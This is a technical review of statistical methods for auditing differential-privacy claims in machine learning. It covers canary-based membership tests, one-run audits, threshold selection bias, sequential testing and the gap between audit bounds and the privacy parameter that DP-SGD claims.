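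XOR illustrates interference, in which the effects of different canaries mix in the output and the auditor can't separate them. Differential privacy protects a record even against an attacker who knows all the others, but a one-run auditor doesn't know the thousands of coin flips that decide which canaries are included. Interference also occurs when a procedure publishes only the total number of included canaries. The auditor's accuracy then falls towards 50% as the number of canaries grows.

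Keinan and colleagues also prove that a one-run audit can approach the true ε if and only if the number of canaries that the output exposes to almost the full extent of ε grows without limit as the auditor adds more canaries. Exposure here is measured for a guesser who doesn't know the other coin flips. Procedures that handle each record separately meet this condition, including randomised response and any other mechanism that adds independent noise to each person's answer.

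DP-SGD adds gradients together, which can mix the signals of different canaries. This mixing makes the audit harder but does not lower the privacy loss that the accountant computes. Giving each canary its own position in the gradient avoids the problem, but it allows at most one canary per model parameter and requires an auditor who can insert artificial gradients.

Letting some canaries share a position can help when positions are scarce. In a test with 1,000 positions, 100 training steps and a claimed ε of 2, Keinan and colleagues made 100 guesses per audit. The average lower bound on ε was 0.49 with one canary per position and 0.62 with eight. More canaries gave the auditor a better choice of extreme scores, but beyond a certain number, interference between canaries outweighed this benefit.

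Keinan and colleagues also suggest telling the guesser the true coin flip after each guess. The proof of the one-run audit already allows for this knowledge, and the guesser can use it to subtract the effects of canaries whose status is known. In a simplified version of DP-SGD with a single step, the ordinary audit got worse with more than five canaries per position, while the adaptive audit, which uses this feedback, kept improving. They have not yet tested the adaptive audit on realistic training.

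### Interference as noise on a channel

Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, reach a similar conclusion through information theory. They treat the training procedure as a noisy channel, each coin flip as a bit the auditor sends through it, and each guess as the bit received. A trade-off curve limits how much information about each bit can get through, which sets a minimum error rate. With μ = 1, for example, an attacker who must guess for every canary gets at least 31% wrong.

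Xiang and colleagues prove that the auditor can't reach the minimum error if the guess about one canary also depends on the coin flips for other canaries. Those flips act as additional noise, so even the best possible attack makes too many errors and the lower bound stays below the true parameter. Adding canaries reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove this bias. Interference between canaries can also make the errors depend on one another, in which case 1,000 guesses may provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate runs.

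They recommend arranging audits to avoid interference wherever possible. When the guesses are independent, their method gives tight bounds for several common mechanisms. A follow-up by Xiang, Wang and colleagues, *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025), also reports tight results for (ε, δ)-private algorithms. These results are compatible with the limits that Keinan and colleagues found, which rule out tight audits of only some mechanisms.

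### Adding up the signal instead of guessing

Turning a score into a guess loses information. A canary that barely makes it into the highest-scoring group counts as much as one with a far higher score, and the canaries in the middle don't count. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves.

Their auditor has white-box access and inserts canary gradients with a single non-zero position. At each of T steps, the auditor reads the noisy gradient at that position. The score is the sum of these readings divided by √T. For a canary that was left out, the readings contain only noise. For an included canary, they also contain a signal of size C whenever the canary enters the batch, which happens with probability q. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the scores follow

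- without the canary: a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²;
- with the canary: approximately a normal distribution with mean √T·q·C and variance σ² + q(1 − q)C².

In one of their CIFAR-10 settings, T is 2,500, q is 0.0819, C is 1 and σ is 2.62. Including a canary in training therefore raises its mean score from 0 to about 4.1, or 1.56 standard deviations, and barely changes the spread of its scores.

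The auditor estimates both means and both variances from the scores, draws a 95% confidence region around them, and reports the smallest ε that any point in the region gives at the chosen δ. With 5,000 canaries, the lower bounds reached 63% to 84% of the theoretical ε. At a claimed ε of 8, the bound was about 6.7, compared with 4.7 for the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues and 3.3 for that of Steinke and colleagues on the same task. With 100 canaries, the Gaussian method gave tighter bounds than the other two did with nearly 2,500. Agrawal and colleagues also used the method to detect errors they had deliberately put into the training code.

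The improvement depends on a model of the scores with several assumptions:

- Ordinary training records contribute nothing at the canary's position.
- The canary's gradient has length exactly C at every step.
- Each canary enters each batch independently, with the same probability q.
- The noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step.
- The sum over all steps is close enough to a normal distribution, even in its far tail.

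To check the first assumption, Agrawal and colleagues compared real scores of left-out canaries with pure noise and found close agreement except at the extremes, where there were few scores. The artificial gradient guarantees the second. For the last, they calculated that the normal approximation is off by about 2 × 10⁻⁸ in the relevant tail, far less than the δ of 10⁻⁵.

That calculation assumes the rest of the model is correct, and the reported ε still depends on the assumed shape of the tails. The confidence region in the main experiments also uses resampling, which guarantees the stated coverage only as the number of scores grows large. Steinke and colleagues' method gives much lower bounds, but a developer accused on the basis of one would have fewer assumptions to dispute.

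### Choosing canaries that interfere less

An auditor who can only add ordinary records and query the final model can't give each canary its own position. The model uses the same weights for every image, so learning one canary can change its predictions for another. The problem is worst when two canaries are similar, because a model that has learned one may also do well on the other, even if the other wasn't in the training set.

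In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) account for this when selecting canaries. Their method, IBIS, first estimates how strongly each training image affects the model's score on that image and on the others, then picks images that strongly affect their own scores but have little effect on one another's. It then adjusts the canaries' pixels to make them easier to detect, penalizing pairs that the model represents similarly. This preparation requires three additional training runs, regardless of the number of canaries.

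On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 canaries, the penalty reduced the measured interference about tenfold and raised the true positive rate from 11% to 31% at a false positive rate of 5%. The next table gives true positive rates averaged over 15 runs at the same false positive rate.

| Canaries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBIS | 31% | 35% |
| Images with wrong labels | 22% | 33% |
| Metagradient, an earlier optimisation method | 15% | not tested |
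| Random images | 5% | 6% |

Random images did no better than chance on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, giving images the wrong label worked almost as well as IBIS. Results also varied between runs. The lowest rate for IBIS on CIFAR-10 was 17%, and an auditor with only one run can't tell whether it was unlucky.

IBIS prepared the CIFAR-10 canaries in 1.2 hours, compared with the 96 to 120 hours reported for Metagradient. It also had higher detection rates, but the two methods performed about equally well in a separate experiment on auditing differential privacy.

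*UniAud* (2025) describes black-box one-run audits as significantly looser than white-box ones, so one-run audits are least informative for outsiders with the least access to the model. Dagréou and colleagues find that one-run audits perform worse than multi-run audits even with better canaries. They leave open whether further improvements could close the gap.

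## How do small samples and late threshold choices distort the result?

The number of guesses limits what an audit can prove, even if the attack is flawless and regardless of how many models the auditor trains. If an attack makes no errors in n runs of each kind, the 97.5% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on each error rate is about 3.7/n. The table shows the highest lower bounds an auditor could then report.

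| Runs of each kind | Upper bound on each error rate | Highest ε_lower, direct formula | Highest μ_lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.037% | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.0037% | 10.2 | 7.9 |

With the direct formula, each additional unit of ε multiplies the number of runs required by about 2.7. Contradicting a claim of ε = 8 takes about 11,000 runs of each kind with no errors, and contradicting a claim of ε = 10 takes about 81,000. The ceiling on μ is rarely a problem, since ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a μ of only 2.

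Jagielski and colleagues noted in 2020 that any reported bound is limited by both the proven ε and a ceiling set by the number of trials. With 500 trials and 99% confidence, that ceiling was 4.54. It therefore helps to compare a reported bound with the ceiling as well as with the developer's claim.

Raw error rates from small samples can also exaggerate the leakage. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes an extreme case in which an attack answers "member" only once and happens to be right, which makes the estimated ε infinite unless the auditor accounts for chance.

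### How many runs it takes to detect a violation

Suppose a developer claims μ = 1 but the true value is 1.2, which at δ = 10⁻⁵ means an ε of 5.4 instead of 4.4. The best attack, with its threshold halfway between the two means, has false positive and false negative rates of 27.4% each. If the claim were true, no attack could have both rates below 30.9%. With about 725 runs of each kind, the auditor has a roughly even chance of detecting this difference of 3.4 percentage points.

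The next table gives approximate numbers for other violations of the same claim, at 95% confidence.

| True μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Runs of each kind for an even chance of detection | Runs of each kind for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.9 | 2,800 | 4,600 |
| 1.2 | 5.4 | 725 | 1,200 |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 135 | 210 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 45 | 65 |

Kutta and colleagues give the general rule that the required sample grows with the inverse square of the distance between the attack's error rates and the claimed curve, so a violation half as large takes about four times as many runs. They also observe that auditors often use samples 100 to 1,000 times larger than necessary because they don't know the size of the violation beforehand.

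That is feasible for a mechanism that adds noise to a single number. An auditor who has to train a model for every run may have too few runs to detect a violation. With 100 runs of each kind, an audit would miss a true μ of 1.5 more than half the time, even with the best possible attack and threshold. A real attack makes more errors, so it needs more runs or may never detect the violation.

### Reporting the best of many thresholds

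An auditor with 1,000 scores of each kind can place the threshold between any two neighbouring scores, which allows up to about 2,000 choices. Each choice gives slightly different error counts and a different lower bound. Several published audits calculate the bound at many thresholds and report the highest one.

Each of these bounds holds with 95% confidence if the auditor chose its threshold in advance. Picking the highest bound after seeing the results introduces selection bias, because that bound usually comes from a threshold where the attack did well by chance, so it no longer holds with 95% confidence.

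Nasr and colleagues argued that audits with the Gaussian formula don't need separate data to choose the threshold, because every threshold on a Gaussian curve gives the same μ. They conceded that a bound is "technically not valid" if the same observations are used to choose the threshold and compute the bound, but they followed common practice and reported the maximum.

Dorseuil and colleagues point out that all thresholds give the same μ only when it is calculated from the true error rates. The measured rates fluctuate around the true ones, so the calculated μ fluctuates too, and taking the maximum across thresholds picks out the upward fluctuations. They found that several later audits had relied on the same argument to justify reporting the maximum.

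Choosing the threshold on separate data is valid, but Modi and colleagues warn that it can make an audit much looser unless the sample is very large. Their main results therefore use the best threshold and a Gaussian curve to convert the result to ε. They acknowledge that both steps can inflate the bound, and an appendix gives the results with and without them. Their main comparison, between ordinary DP-SGD and a modified version that leaks less, comes out the same either way. Selection bias matters more when an auditor uses the bound to accuse a developer of a false claim.

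### How often the reported bound is too high

Dorseuil and colleagues measured the bias in a simulation where they knew the true parameter, μ. They drew scores for models without the canary from a normal distribution with mean 0, and scores for models with the canary from a normal distribution with mean μ. Both distributions had variance 1, so comparing a score with a threshold was the best possible attack. They simulated 10,000 audits for each combination of μ and sample size and counted how often the reported lower bound exceeded μ. At 95% confidence, this miscoverage rate should be at most 5%.

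The table gives the miscoverage for audits that report the best of all thresholds.

| True μ | 100 runs of each kind | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 13.4% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 16.4% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 8.9% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 3.4% | 15.3% |

In the worst case, nearly one audit in five would reject a privacy claim that is exactly right. At 99% confidence, miscoverage reached 3.0%, above the permitted 1%.

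Larger samples make the problem more frequent, although they bring the reported bound closer to the true value. This is likely because a larger sample has enough errors to count at more thresholds, including extreme ones, and each added threshold is another chance of a lucky result.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the results is invalid, but with 100 runs it still gave a bound above the true μ in less than 5% of audits. The formula for μ_lower has a safety margin because it sets both error rates to their upper limits at once. In the simulation, a threshold fixed in advance gave a bound above the true μ in at most 0.3% of audits. With small samples, this margin was enough to offset the selection bias, but an auditor can't count on that in general.

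### Valid ways to choose a threshold

Dorseuil and colleagues compare five valid methods, all from the existing statistical literature. The earlier example shows how much each method weakens the lower bound on μ. In that example, an attack had 50 false positives and 600 false negatives in 1,000 runs of each kind, and the developer claimed μ = 1. The next table gives each method's lower bound at 95% confidence, assuming that the error rates are also 5% and 60% in any part of the data that a method uses.

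| Method | μ_lower |
|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | 1.18 |
| Held-out data, half of the runs | 1.09 |
| K-fold selection with five folds | 1.08 |
| Bonferroni correction, 10 thresholds | 1.09 |
| Bonferroni correction, 100 thresholds | 1.02 |
| DKW inequality | 0.96 |

Fixing the threshold in advance gives the highest bound here because the example assumes a good threshold. An auditor who knows little about the scores may pick a poor one. This risk is greater with the direct formula than with the Gaussian formula.

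Choosing the threshold on held-out runs requires no assumption about the curve, but it leaves fewer runs for computing the bound. A threshold chosen from a small sample may also be poor.

Held-out data keep an audit from wrongly reporting a violation, but they don't guarantee a useful threshold, so the criterion for choosing the threshold also matters. In their audit of synthetic-data software, Ganev and colleagues picked the threshold with the largest difference between the true and false positive rates on 2,000 validation outputs. This difference changed smoothly from one threshold to the next. When they instead maximised the estimated μ, the procedure could select a threshold so low that the attack flagged far too many non-members, and the bound on the test data fell to zero. They suggest this explains why earlier audits of such software found no leakage under strong privacy settings.

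With a **Bonferroni correction**, the auditor fixes a list of m thresholds and divides the permitted error probability among them, so each upper bound gets an error probability of γ/(2m) instead of γ/2. All the bounds hold simultaneously with the stated confidence, so the auditor may report the best one. The bounds become looser as the list grows.

The list of thresholds must not depend on the scores that the auditor will count. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes a way to build the list from separate calibration runs. The auditor chooses K thresholds that divide the calibration scores into K + 1 equal groups. The calibration runs are used only to place the thresholds, and every audit run counts towards the bound.

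**The DKW inequality.** Named after Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, this result limits how far the measured distribution of scores can deviate from the true one at any point. It covers every possible threshold at once, so the auditor needs no list. The margin added to each error rate is

√(ln(2/γ) / (2n)).

With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, this margin is 4.3 percentage points at every threshold. That is tolerable for an error rate near 25% but far too large for one near zero, because an observed rate of 0.1% gets an upper bound of 4.4%. The DKW inequality therefore works best with the Gaussian formula, which lets the auditor use a threshold in the middle. If the trade-off curve in the example is Gaussian, such a threshold would raise the DKW bound from 0.96 to about 1.13. The Bonferroni correction with 100 thresholds would give about 1.09 at the same threshold.

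In K-fold selection, the auditor divides the scores into K equal parts, chooses a threshold on one part and calculates the bound from the others. The auditor repeats this with each part in turn and reports the largest of the K bounds. To account for choosing the largest, each bound is allowed only 1/K of the permitted error probability. With five parts, each bound uses 80% of the data. Dorseuil and colleagues know of no earlier privacy audit that used this method.

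### The same problem in one-run audits

In a one-run audit, the number of guesses replaces the threshold. Steinke et al. and Mahloujifar et al. each calculated the bound for several numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound.

Steinke and colleagues prove a variant of their theorem that lets the number of guesses depend on the scores, with a different allowance for δ. The auditor must still make the guesses from the model's output alone, without knowing the coin flips that decided which canaries to include. An auditor who picks the number of guesses that gives the highest bound breaks this rule, because calculating the bound requires checking the guesses against the coin flips.

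Held-out canaries, the Bonferroni correction and K-fold selection all work in one-run audits. The DKW inequality doesn't, because it requires independent scores, and all the canaries' scores come from the same model. Dorseuil and colleagues have no other bound that holds for every number of guesses at once.

### Six earlier audits recalculated

Dorseuil and colleagues reran the main experiments of six earlier audits to see how much selection had affected published results. They kept each attack and changed only the calculation of the bound. Four of the audits appear in the sections above. The other two are a black-box audit by Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) and a hidden-state audit by Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2025).

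The first number in each table cell is the average lower bound on ε with the original method, and the second is the highest average from any of the valid alternatives. All averages are over 16 repetitions. The confidence level is 99% for the first audit and 95% for the others.

| Audit | Claimed ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 0.69 → 0.88 | 0.94 → 1.10 | |
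| Nasr and colleagues | 0.54 → 0.04 | | 3.11 → 1.84 | 6.83 → 5.38 | ε = 16: 14.08 → 11.95 |
| Steinke and colleagues | 0.55 → 0.36 | 1.13 → 0.85 | 2.04 → 1.67 | 3.57 → 3.09 | |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 0.70 → 0.47 | 1.44 → 1.06 | 2.69 → 2.13 | 5.18 → 4.39 | |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 0.63 → 0.16 | 1.52 → 1.01 | 3.47 → 2.74 | | ε = 10: 9.14 → 8.06 |
| Cebere, Bellet and Papernot | 0.72 → 0.49 | | 3.31 → 3.01 | 7.11 → 6.60 | ε = 12: 10.57 → 9.86; ε = 24: 20.02 → 18.94 |

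In the five audits that had reported the best of many results, the bounds fell by 5% to 93%. The relative drop is largest for strong privacy guarantees, where the attack's signal is weak compared with the random variation in the scores.

The bounds from the white-box audit by Nasr and colleagues changed the most. At a claimed ε of 1, the original bound averaged 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.62, so a result only one standard deviation above the average would have contradicted the claim. Valid methods reduced this bound to almost zero. For claims of 4 and above, the original bounds reached 78% to 88% of the claimed ε, compared with 46% to 75% after the correction. The correction more than doubled the gap between the bounds and the accountant's ε, which a reader of the original figures might have taken to be almost exact. Dorseuil and colleagues used a smaller network than the original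 audit, so the 6.83 in the table is not the figure that Nasr and colleagues published.

The trade-off curve still has an advantage in one-run audits after the correction. At a claimed ε of 8, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method still gives 4.39, compared with 3.09 for Steinke and colleagues' method on the same training runs and canaries.

K-fold selection raised Jagielski and colleagues' bounds by 16% to 40%. Their original method was already valid because they had set aside half of the models for choosing the threshold. K-fold selection makes better use of the same 2,000 models, since each bound uses 800 of each kind instead of 500. The DKW inequality gave an average bound of only 0.70 at a claimed ε of 8. This audit uses the direct formula, and with 1,000 models of each kind, the DKW margin would have limited even a flawless attack to a bound of about 0.73.

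No valid method was best in every experiment. For the white-box audit at a claimed ε of 4, the average bound was 1.84 with the DKW inequality, 1.43 with K-fold selection, 0.92 with held-out data and 0.55 with the Bonferroni correction. An auditor can't try all four and report the highest, because that would be another selection. The second numbers in the table therefore somewhat overstate what an auditor who had to commit to one method would have found. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest K-fold selection as a reasonable default, since it was the best or second-best valid method in every experiment.

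### How much of the drop is bias?

The valid methods are more cautious than they need to be. In the simulation at 95% confidence, their miscoverage never exceeded 0.42%, although 5% would have been acceptable. Dorseuil and colleagues acknowledge that this excess caution causes part of the drop in the recalculated bounds. Tighter valid methods should be possible.

Audits of real models can't separate the effects of small samples and late threshold choices, because measuring miscoverage requires knowing the true parameter, which is available in the simulation but not for a trained network. The 19.4% figure comes from the simulation, which used the best possible attack. Most real audits use weaker attacks, so even an inflated bound tends to stay below the claimed ε. This helped the bias go unnoticed for years. The error becomes more dangerous as attacks improve, because a little random variation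 can push a bound above the true value when it is already close.

Dorseuil and colleagues don't recommend discarding the earlier figures, which are still informative estimates of leakage. But an auditor who wants to show that a developer broke a promise needs a bound that holds at its stated confidence.

### Stopping when the result looks good

An auditor can also distort the result by choosing when to stop. Suppose the auditor tests the claim after every new pair of runs and stops at the first rejection. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the tests are repeated. Kutta and colleagues illustrate this with a standard test of whether the mean of normally distributed data is zero, repeated after each new observation. Although the true mean was zero, about 24% of 1,000 simulated analyses had rejected that hypothesis after 200 observations.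 If the analyst continues indefinitely, a false rejection is certain.

Sequential tests solve this by using a wider margin that keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 5% over the whole audit, however long it lasts. Kutta and colleagues derive the margin from Brownian motion, a mathematical model of a path that moves at random. In their experiments, the auditor checks the result after every ten new pairs of outputs. They prove that if the attack's true error rates lie below the claimed curve, the audit will eventually detect the violation. The expected sample size exceeds the theoretical minimum by at most a logarithmic factor. The false-alarm guarantee is an approximation that improves with the size of the initial sample, whereas Clopper–Pearson bounds are exact for any sample size.

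Kutta and colleagues also applied the test to a one-run audit of an image classifier with 10,000 canaries. The accountant's ε was 6.56 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which they converted to μ = 1.4. They drew 250 random samples from the canary scores and tested several claims on each. The test never rejected μ = 1.4. It rejected a claim of 1.2 in about 35% of the samples and a claim of 1.1 in more than 99.5%, after fewer than 3,000 scores on average. A few hundred scores were enough to reject a claim of 0.8. All the samples came from the same trained model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. They also don't claim that the method withstands every kind of dependence between canaries.

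*Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) tests (ε, δ) claims with the maximum mean discrepancy, a general measure of how much two distributions differ. Kutta and colleagues compared their own test with that paper's published results on a faulty mechanism that computes an average with Gaussian noise. At a claimed ε of 0.1, their test needed about 72 samples on average, while the discrepancy test needed 562. Above an ε of about 0.43, the discrepancy test could not detect this fault however much data was collected. Kutta and colleagues caution that the comparison covers only a few simple mechanisms, and that the discrepancy test may work better for outputs with many dimensions.

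### Deciding the plan beforehand

Besides choosing among thresholds, an auditor may also introduce selection by trying several canaries, attacks or scoring rules and publishing the most successful. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) show how an auditor can commit to these choices in advance. They audited Private Evolution, which generates synthetic text from the data of many users. A server sends all users the same candidate texts, and each user's device votes for the candidates closest to that user's own texts. The server sees only the vote totals with Gaussian noise added.

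Aketi and colleagues declared eight attacks before the final evaluation and tested each on five canaries, each a whole user. They designed the attacks on public data and fixed the thresholds on a separate calibration set. For each attack, they divided the permitted 5% error probability equally among the five canaries, then divided each canary's 1% among the four confidence bounds in the formula. This let them report the highest of the attack's five results at 95% confidence.

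Such strict corrections are practical when each trial takes little compute. Aketi and colleagues ran a million trials with the canary and a million without, since each trial required only a new noisy vote count, not model training. The accountant's ε was 1.695. Attacks with natural text gave lower bounds on ε of up to 0.68, and attacks with random strings gave up to 1.11.

They treated each of the eight attacks as a separate experiment, so they did not correct for having tried eight. The 95% confidence therefore applies to each attack's result individually. To claim 95% confidence for the best of the eight, they would have had to divide the permitted error probability by eight again. With a million trials of each kind, this would probably have lowered the bound only slightly.

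## How much does the result depend on the strength of the attack?

How close an audit's lower bound comes to the true privacy parameter depends mainly on the strength of the attack. An auditor who fixes every choice in advance and corrects for every comparison keeps the bound from being too high, but it can still be far below the true value.

The true error rates of the optimal test give a point on the trade-off curve. A weaker attack makes more errors, so its point lies above the curve and underestimates μ. Running more trials measures the attack's error rates more precisely but doesn't correct this underestimate.

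Suppose a developer claims μ = 1, but the true value is 1.5. With the optimal test, about 135 runs of each kind give an even chance of detecting the violation. Now suppose the auditor's score contains extra random noise that quadruples its variance. The scores with and without the canary are then only 0.75 standard deviations apart instead of 1.5. At a false positive rate of 5%, this attack detects the canary about 19% of the time, while the claim permits 26% and the optimal test would reach 44%. The auditor can expect a lower bound on μ of about 0.59 from 1,000 runs of each kind and about 0.73 from 100,000. The bound approaches 0.75 as the number of runs grows, which is below the claimed 1, so even an unlimited number of runs would not contradict the claim.

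### Sources of a low bound

The attack's score may ignore information that the auditor has. HAMP, a defence without a privacy proof, replaces a model's confidence values with values from random noise images and leaves the predicted label unchanged. This hides membership from scores that depend on confidence. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack that ignores confidence and checks whether the model correctly labels 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image. It identified 28.5% of the mislabelled canaries in the training set at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

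The canary may also have little effect on the model. Modi and colleagues audited the same type of CIFAR-10 classifier with several canaries at a claimed ε of 10. The lower bound was 0.47 with a mislabelled photograph, 1.14 with an image altered to fool the classifier, and 2.93 with an image built along the direction in which the training images vary least. They also found that a blank record can't be used to audit a simple network that classifies shopping histories, because an input of zeros passes no signal through the network. In such cases a better score may not help, because the datasets with and without the canary have a higher trade-off curve than the worst pair of neighbouring datasets. The other training records can also raise this curve.

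The auditor may see only the final weights, while the accountant's trade-off curve is computed for an attacker who sees every noisy update. Even the best attack on the final weights may then have a higher curve than the accountant's.

Reanalyzing the same observations can raise a low bound only if the cause is a weak score. If the cause is the canary or the attacker's limited access, the low bound may reflect real protection for that record against that attacker, but it provides little evidence about other records or better-informed attackers.

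### Results at each level of access

Nasr and colleagues measured how the bound changes as the auditor loses access. When the auditor could see every update and used an artificial gradient as the canary, their Bayesian lower bound was about 7 at a claimed ε of 8. The result was similar for two kinds of image classifier, a network trained on shopping records, and a model trained on random pixels and labels, so the choice of training data made little difference at this level of access.

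They then let the auditor see every update but insert only an image. The auditor adjusts the image until its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the average gradient of ordinary images, so that the two gradients interfere less. For claimed values of ε below 10, this attack gave almost tight bounds with a Wide ResNet, a relatively large image classifier, but much looser bounds with a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Most of the leakage appeared early, and the first 250 updates gave a higher bound than all 2,500 together.

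The 2023 black-box result was far lower. Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a canary image and 1,000 without it, and scored each model by the probability it gave to the canary's label. At a claimed ε of 8, the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 gave a bound of about 1.6. The smaller network and the shopping classifier gave bounds far below this, and the random data gave none above zero. The Wide ResNet was over 70% accurate, while the smaller network and the shopping classifier were both below 50%, which suggests that a model's predictions reveal little when the model has learned little.

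The score could separate the two groups of models when the signal was clear. When Nasr and colleagues kept the clipping but left out the noise, a similar black-box audit gave bounds from 23 to 41, depending on the clipping limit. The loosest limit gave the highest bound, close to the maximum of 44 for that number of models. With noise, they could not tell how much of the drop came from the auditor's limited access and how much from random batches, which also raise the trade-off curve.

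### Choosing the starting weights

The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, because those weights don't depend on the private data. Auditors had usually started from random weights, sometimes the same ones in every run. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) instead chose weights that make the canary as easy to detect as possible.

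They first trained a model without differential privacy on data similar to the private data. For CIFAR-10, they made 300 passes through CIFAR-100 and then 100 passes through half of CIFAR-10. They then started private training on the other half from the resulting weights. Because the model already handled ordinary images well, their gradients were small. The canary still produced a large gradient, so its effect was easier to detect in the updates and the final model.

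The attack needs only the final model's error on the canary. Annamalai and De Cristofaro also put every record into every batch, which removed the uncertainty about random sampling. The table shows the average lower bounds at a claimed ε of 10.

| Private training | Random starting weights | Chosen starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), whole network | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10, whole network | 0.69 | 4.96 |
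| CIFAR-10, last layer only | 7.69 | 8.30 |

The first two rows come from 100 models with the canary and 100 without, and the last row comes from 500 of each. Each figure uses the threshold that gave the best result on the same scores the figure was calculated from, which Dorseuil and colleagues found inflates the bounds. On CIFAR-10, the difference between the columns is too large to come from this inflation alone, since both columns use the same calculation.

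Smaller datasets gave tighter audits. With 1,000 training records, the bounds rose to 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. Higher clipping limits made the audits looser. Annamalai and De Cristofaro attribute both effects to the amount of noise relative to the canary's signal.

A developer who starts from random weights never gives an attacker this advantage. But many developers adapt a public model to private data, and a good public model is likely to produce small gradients for ordinary records too. In the last row of the table, the network's earlier layers were trained on public data and stayed fixed, and the bound was 7.69 even without specially chosen weights for the last layer.

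### Crafting the gradients before training

An ordinary canary rarely produces the strongest gradient the accountant allows, because its gradient changes in size as the model learns and may shrink well below the clipping limit. In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) avoid this by letting the auditor specify the canary's gradients directly. The auditor must fix the whole sequence before training starts and sees only the final weights. In Nasr and colleagues' audit, the auditor instead tests every noisy update separately.

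The crafted gradient has the same form as in that audit, with its full length C at a single position. A short calculation shows why this works if the gradient enters every batch. The calculation assumes that the other records contribute nothing at that position, and it omits the learning rate and batch size because they scale the signal and the noise equally.

1. In each step, the canary moves the chosen weight by C, and the noise moves it by a random amount with standard deviation σC.
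2. After T steps, the canary has moved the weight by T·C in total.
3. The noise from separate steps partly cancels, so its total has a standard deviation of only √T·σC.
4. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives μ = √T/σ.

An attacker who sees all T updates has μ = 1/σ for each step, and combining the steps gives √T/σ, the same as for an attacker who sees only the sum of the updates. With 100 steps and σ = 10, both attackers have μ = 1. Seeing the separate updates doesn't help, because their sum already contains all the information about whether the canary was present.

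In Cebere and colleagues' experiments, this attack gave lower bounds that matched the accountant's ε when the crafted gradient entered every step. The auditor can choose almost any position in a large network but has to choose more carefully in a small one, presumably because ordinary gradients are harder to avoid there. When Dorseuil and colleagues recalculated the audit with valid thresholds, it still gave a lower bound of 6.60 at a claimed ε of 8.

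### Can hidden updates protect a record?

If the canary takes part only in the first of T steps, it moves the weight by C once, while the noise keeps accumulating to a standard deviation of √T·σC. If the later gradients don't depend on the weights, an attacker who sees only the final weights has μ = 1/(σ√T), compared with 1/σ for an attacker who sees the first update. With σ = 1 and T = 100, these values are 0.1 and 1.

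This effect is called privacy amplification by iteration. Cebere and colleagues trace it to a 2018 proof by Feldman and colleagues, which covers contractive training steps. A step is contractive if two copies of a model with slightly different weights never move further apart when both take it. The record's influence therefore can't grow, and every later step adds new noise that helps hide it. For DP-SGD, the proof applies to convex problems, whose error surface is shaped like a single bowl.

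Neural networks aren't convex, so a small difference between two copies can grow. Different weights lead to different gradients on the same batch, so later batches may carry the record's influence forward even though they don't contain the record. Other researchers have proved some amplification without convexity, but only if training keeps the weights within a bounded region or shrinks them strongly at each step. Cebere and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic for large networks.

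To find out how bad the non-convex case can be, they designed an attack in which the auditor also chooses the error surface. This lets the auditor influence the gradients of ordinary records in the steps without the canary. The result depended on the batch size:

- With batches that are large compared with the variance of the noise, the attack reached the accountant's upper bound, so hiding the updates gave no additional protection.
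- With small batches, a gap remained. Cebere and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that hiding the updates does help in non-convex training, though less than in convex training.

These experiments assume that the attacker knows which records are in each batch. This separates the effect of hidden updates from that of random sampling, but most attackers would know less. The experiments also keep the learning rate constant, because an auditor could otherwise set it to zero in every step without the canary and trivially prevent later noise from covering the signal.

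Hidden updates also complicate the conversion to ε. Modi and colleagues give a two-step example in which the first step's random result decides whether the second step uses the record. Half the time the final output contains no information about the record, so the trade-off curve isn't Gaussian, which is also the case with random batches.

### Two readings of the gap

When an audit of the final model gives a bound far below the claimed ε, one explanation is that the accountant's ε allows for stronger attackers than are realistic. A developer who never publishes intermediate models, computes all gradients internally and starts from random weights rules out most of the attacks above. If the accountant's calculation included these restrictions, the developer might be able to add less noise and train a more accurate model with the same protection.

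The alternative explanation is that nobody has found the right attack yet, and earlier gaps give some reason to take it seriously. In 2021, auditors with access to every update obtained a lower bound below 1 for a CIFAR-10 model with a claimed ε of 8. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues obtained about 7 with the same access, mainly by using the trade-off curve to convert the attack's error rates into a bound. The bounds from final-model audits then rose in much the same way once auditors chose better starting weights and gradients. A developer who had reduced the noise after the early results would have given people less protection than they needed.

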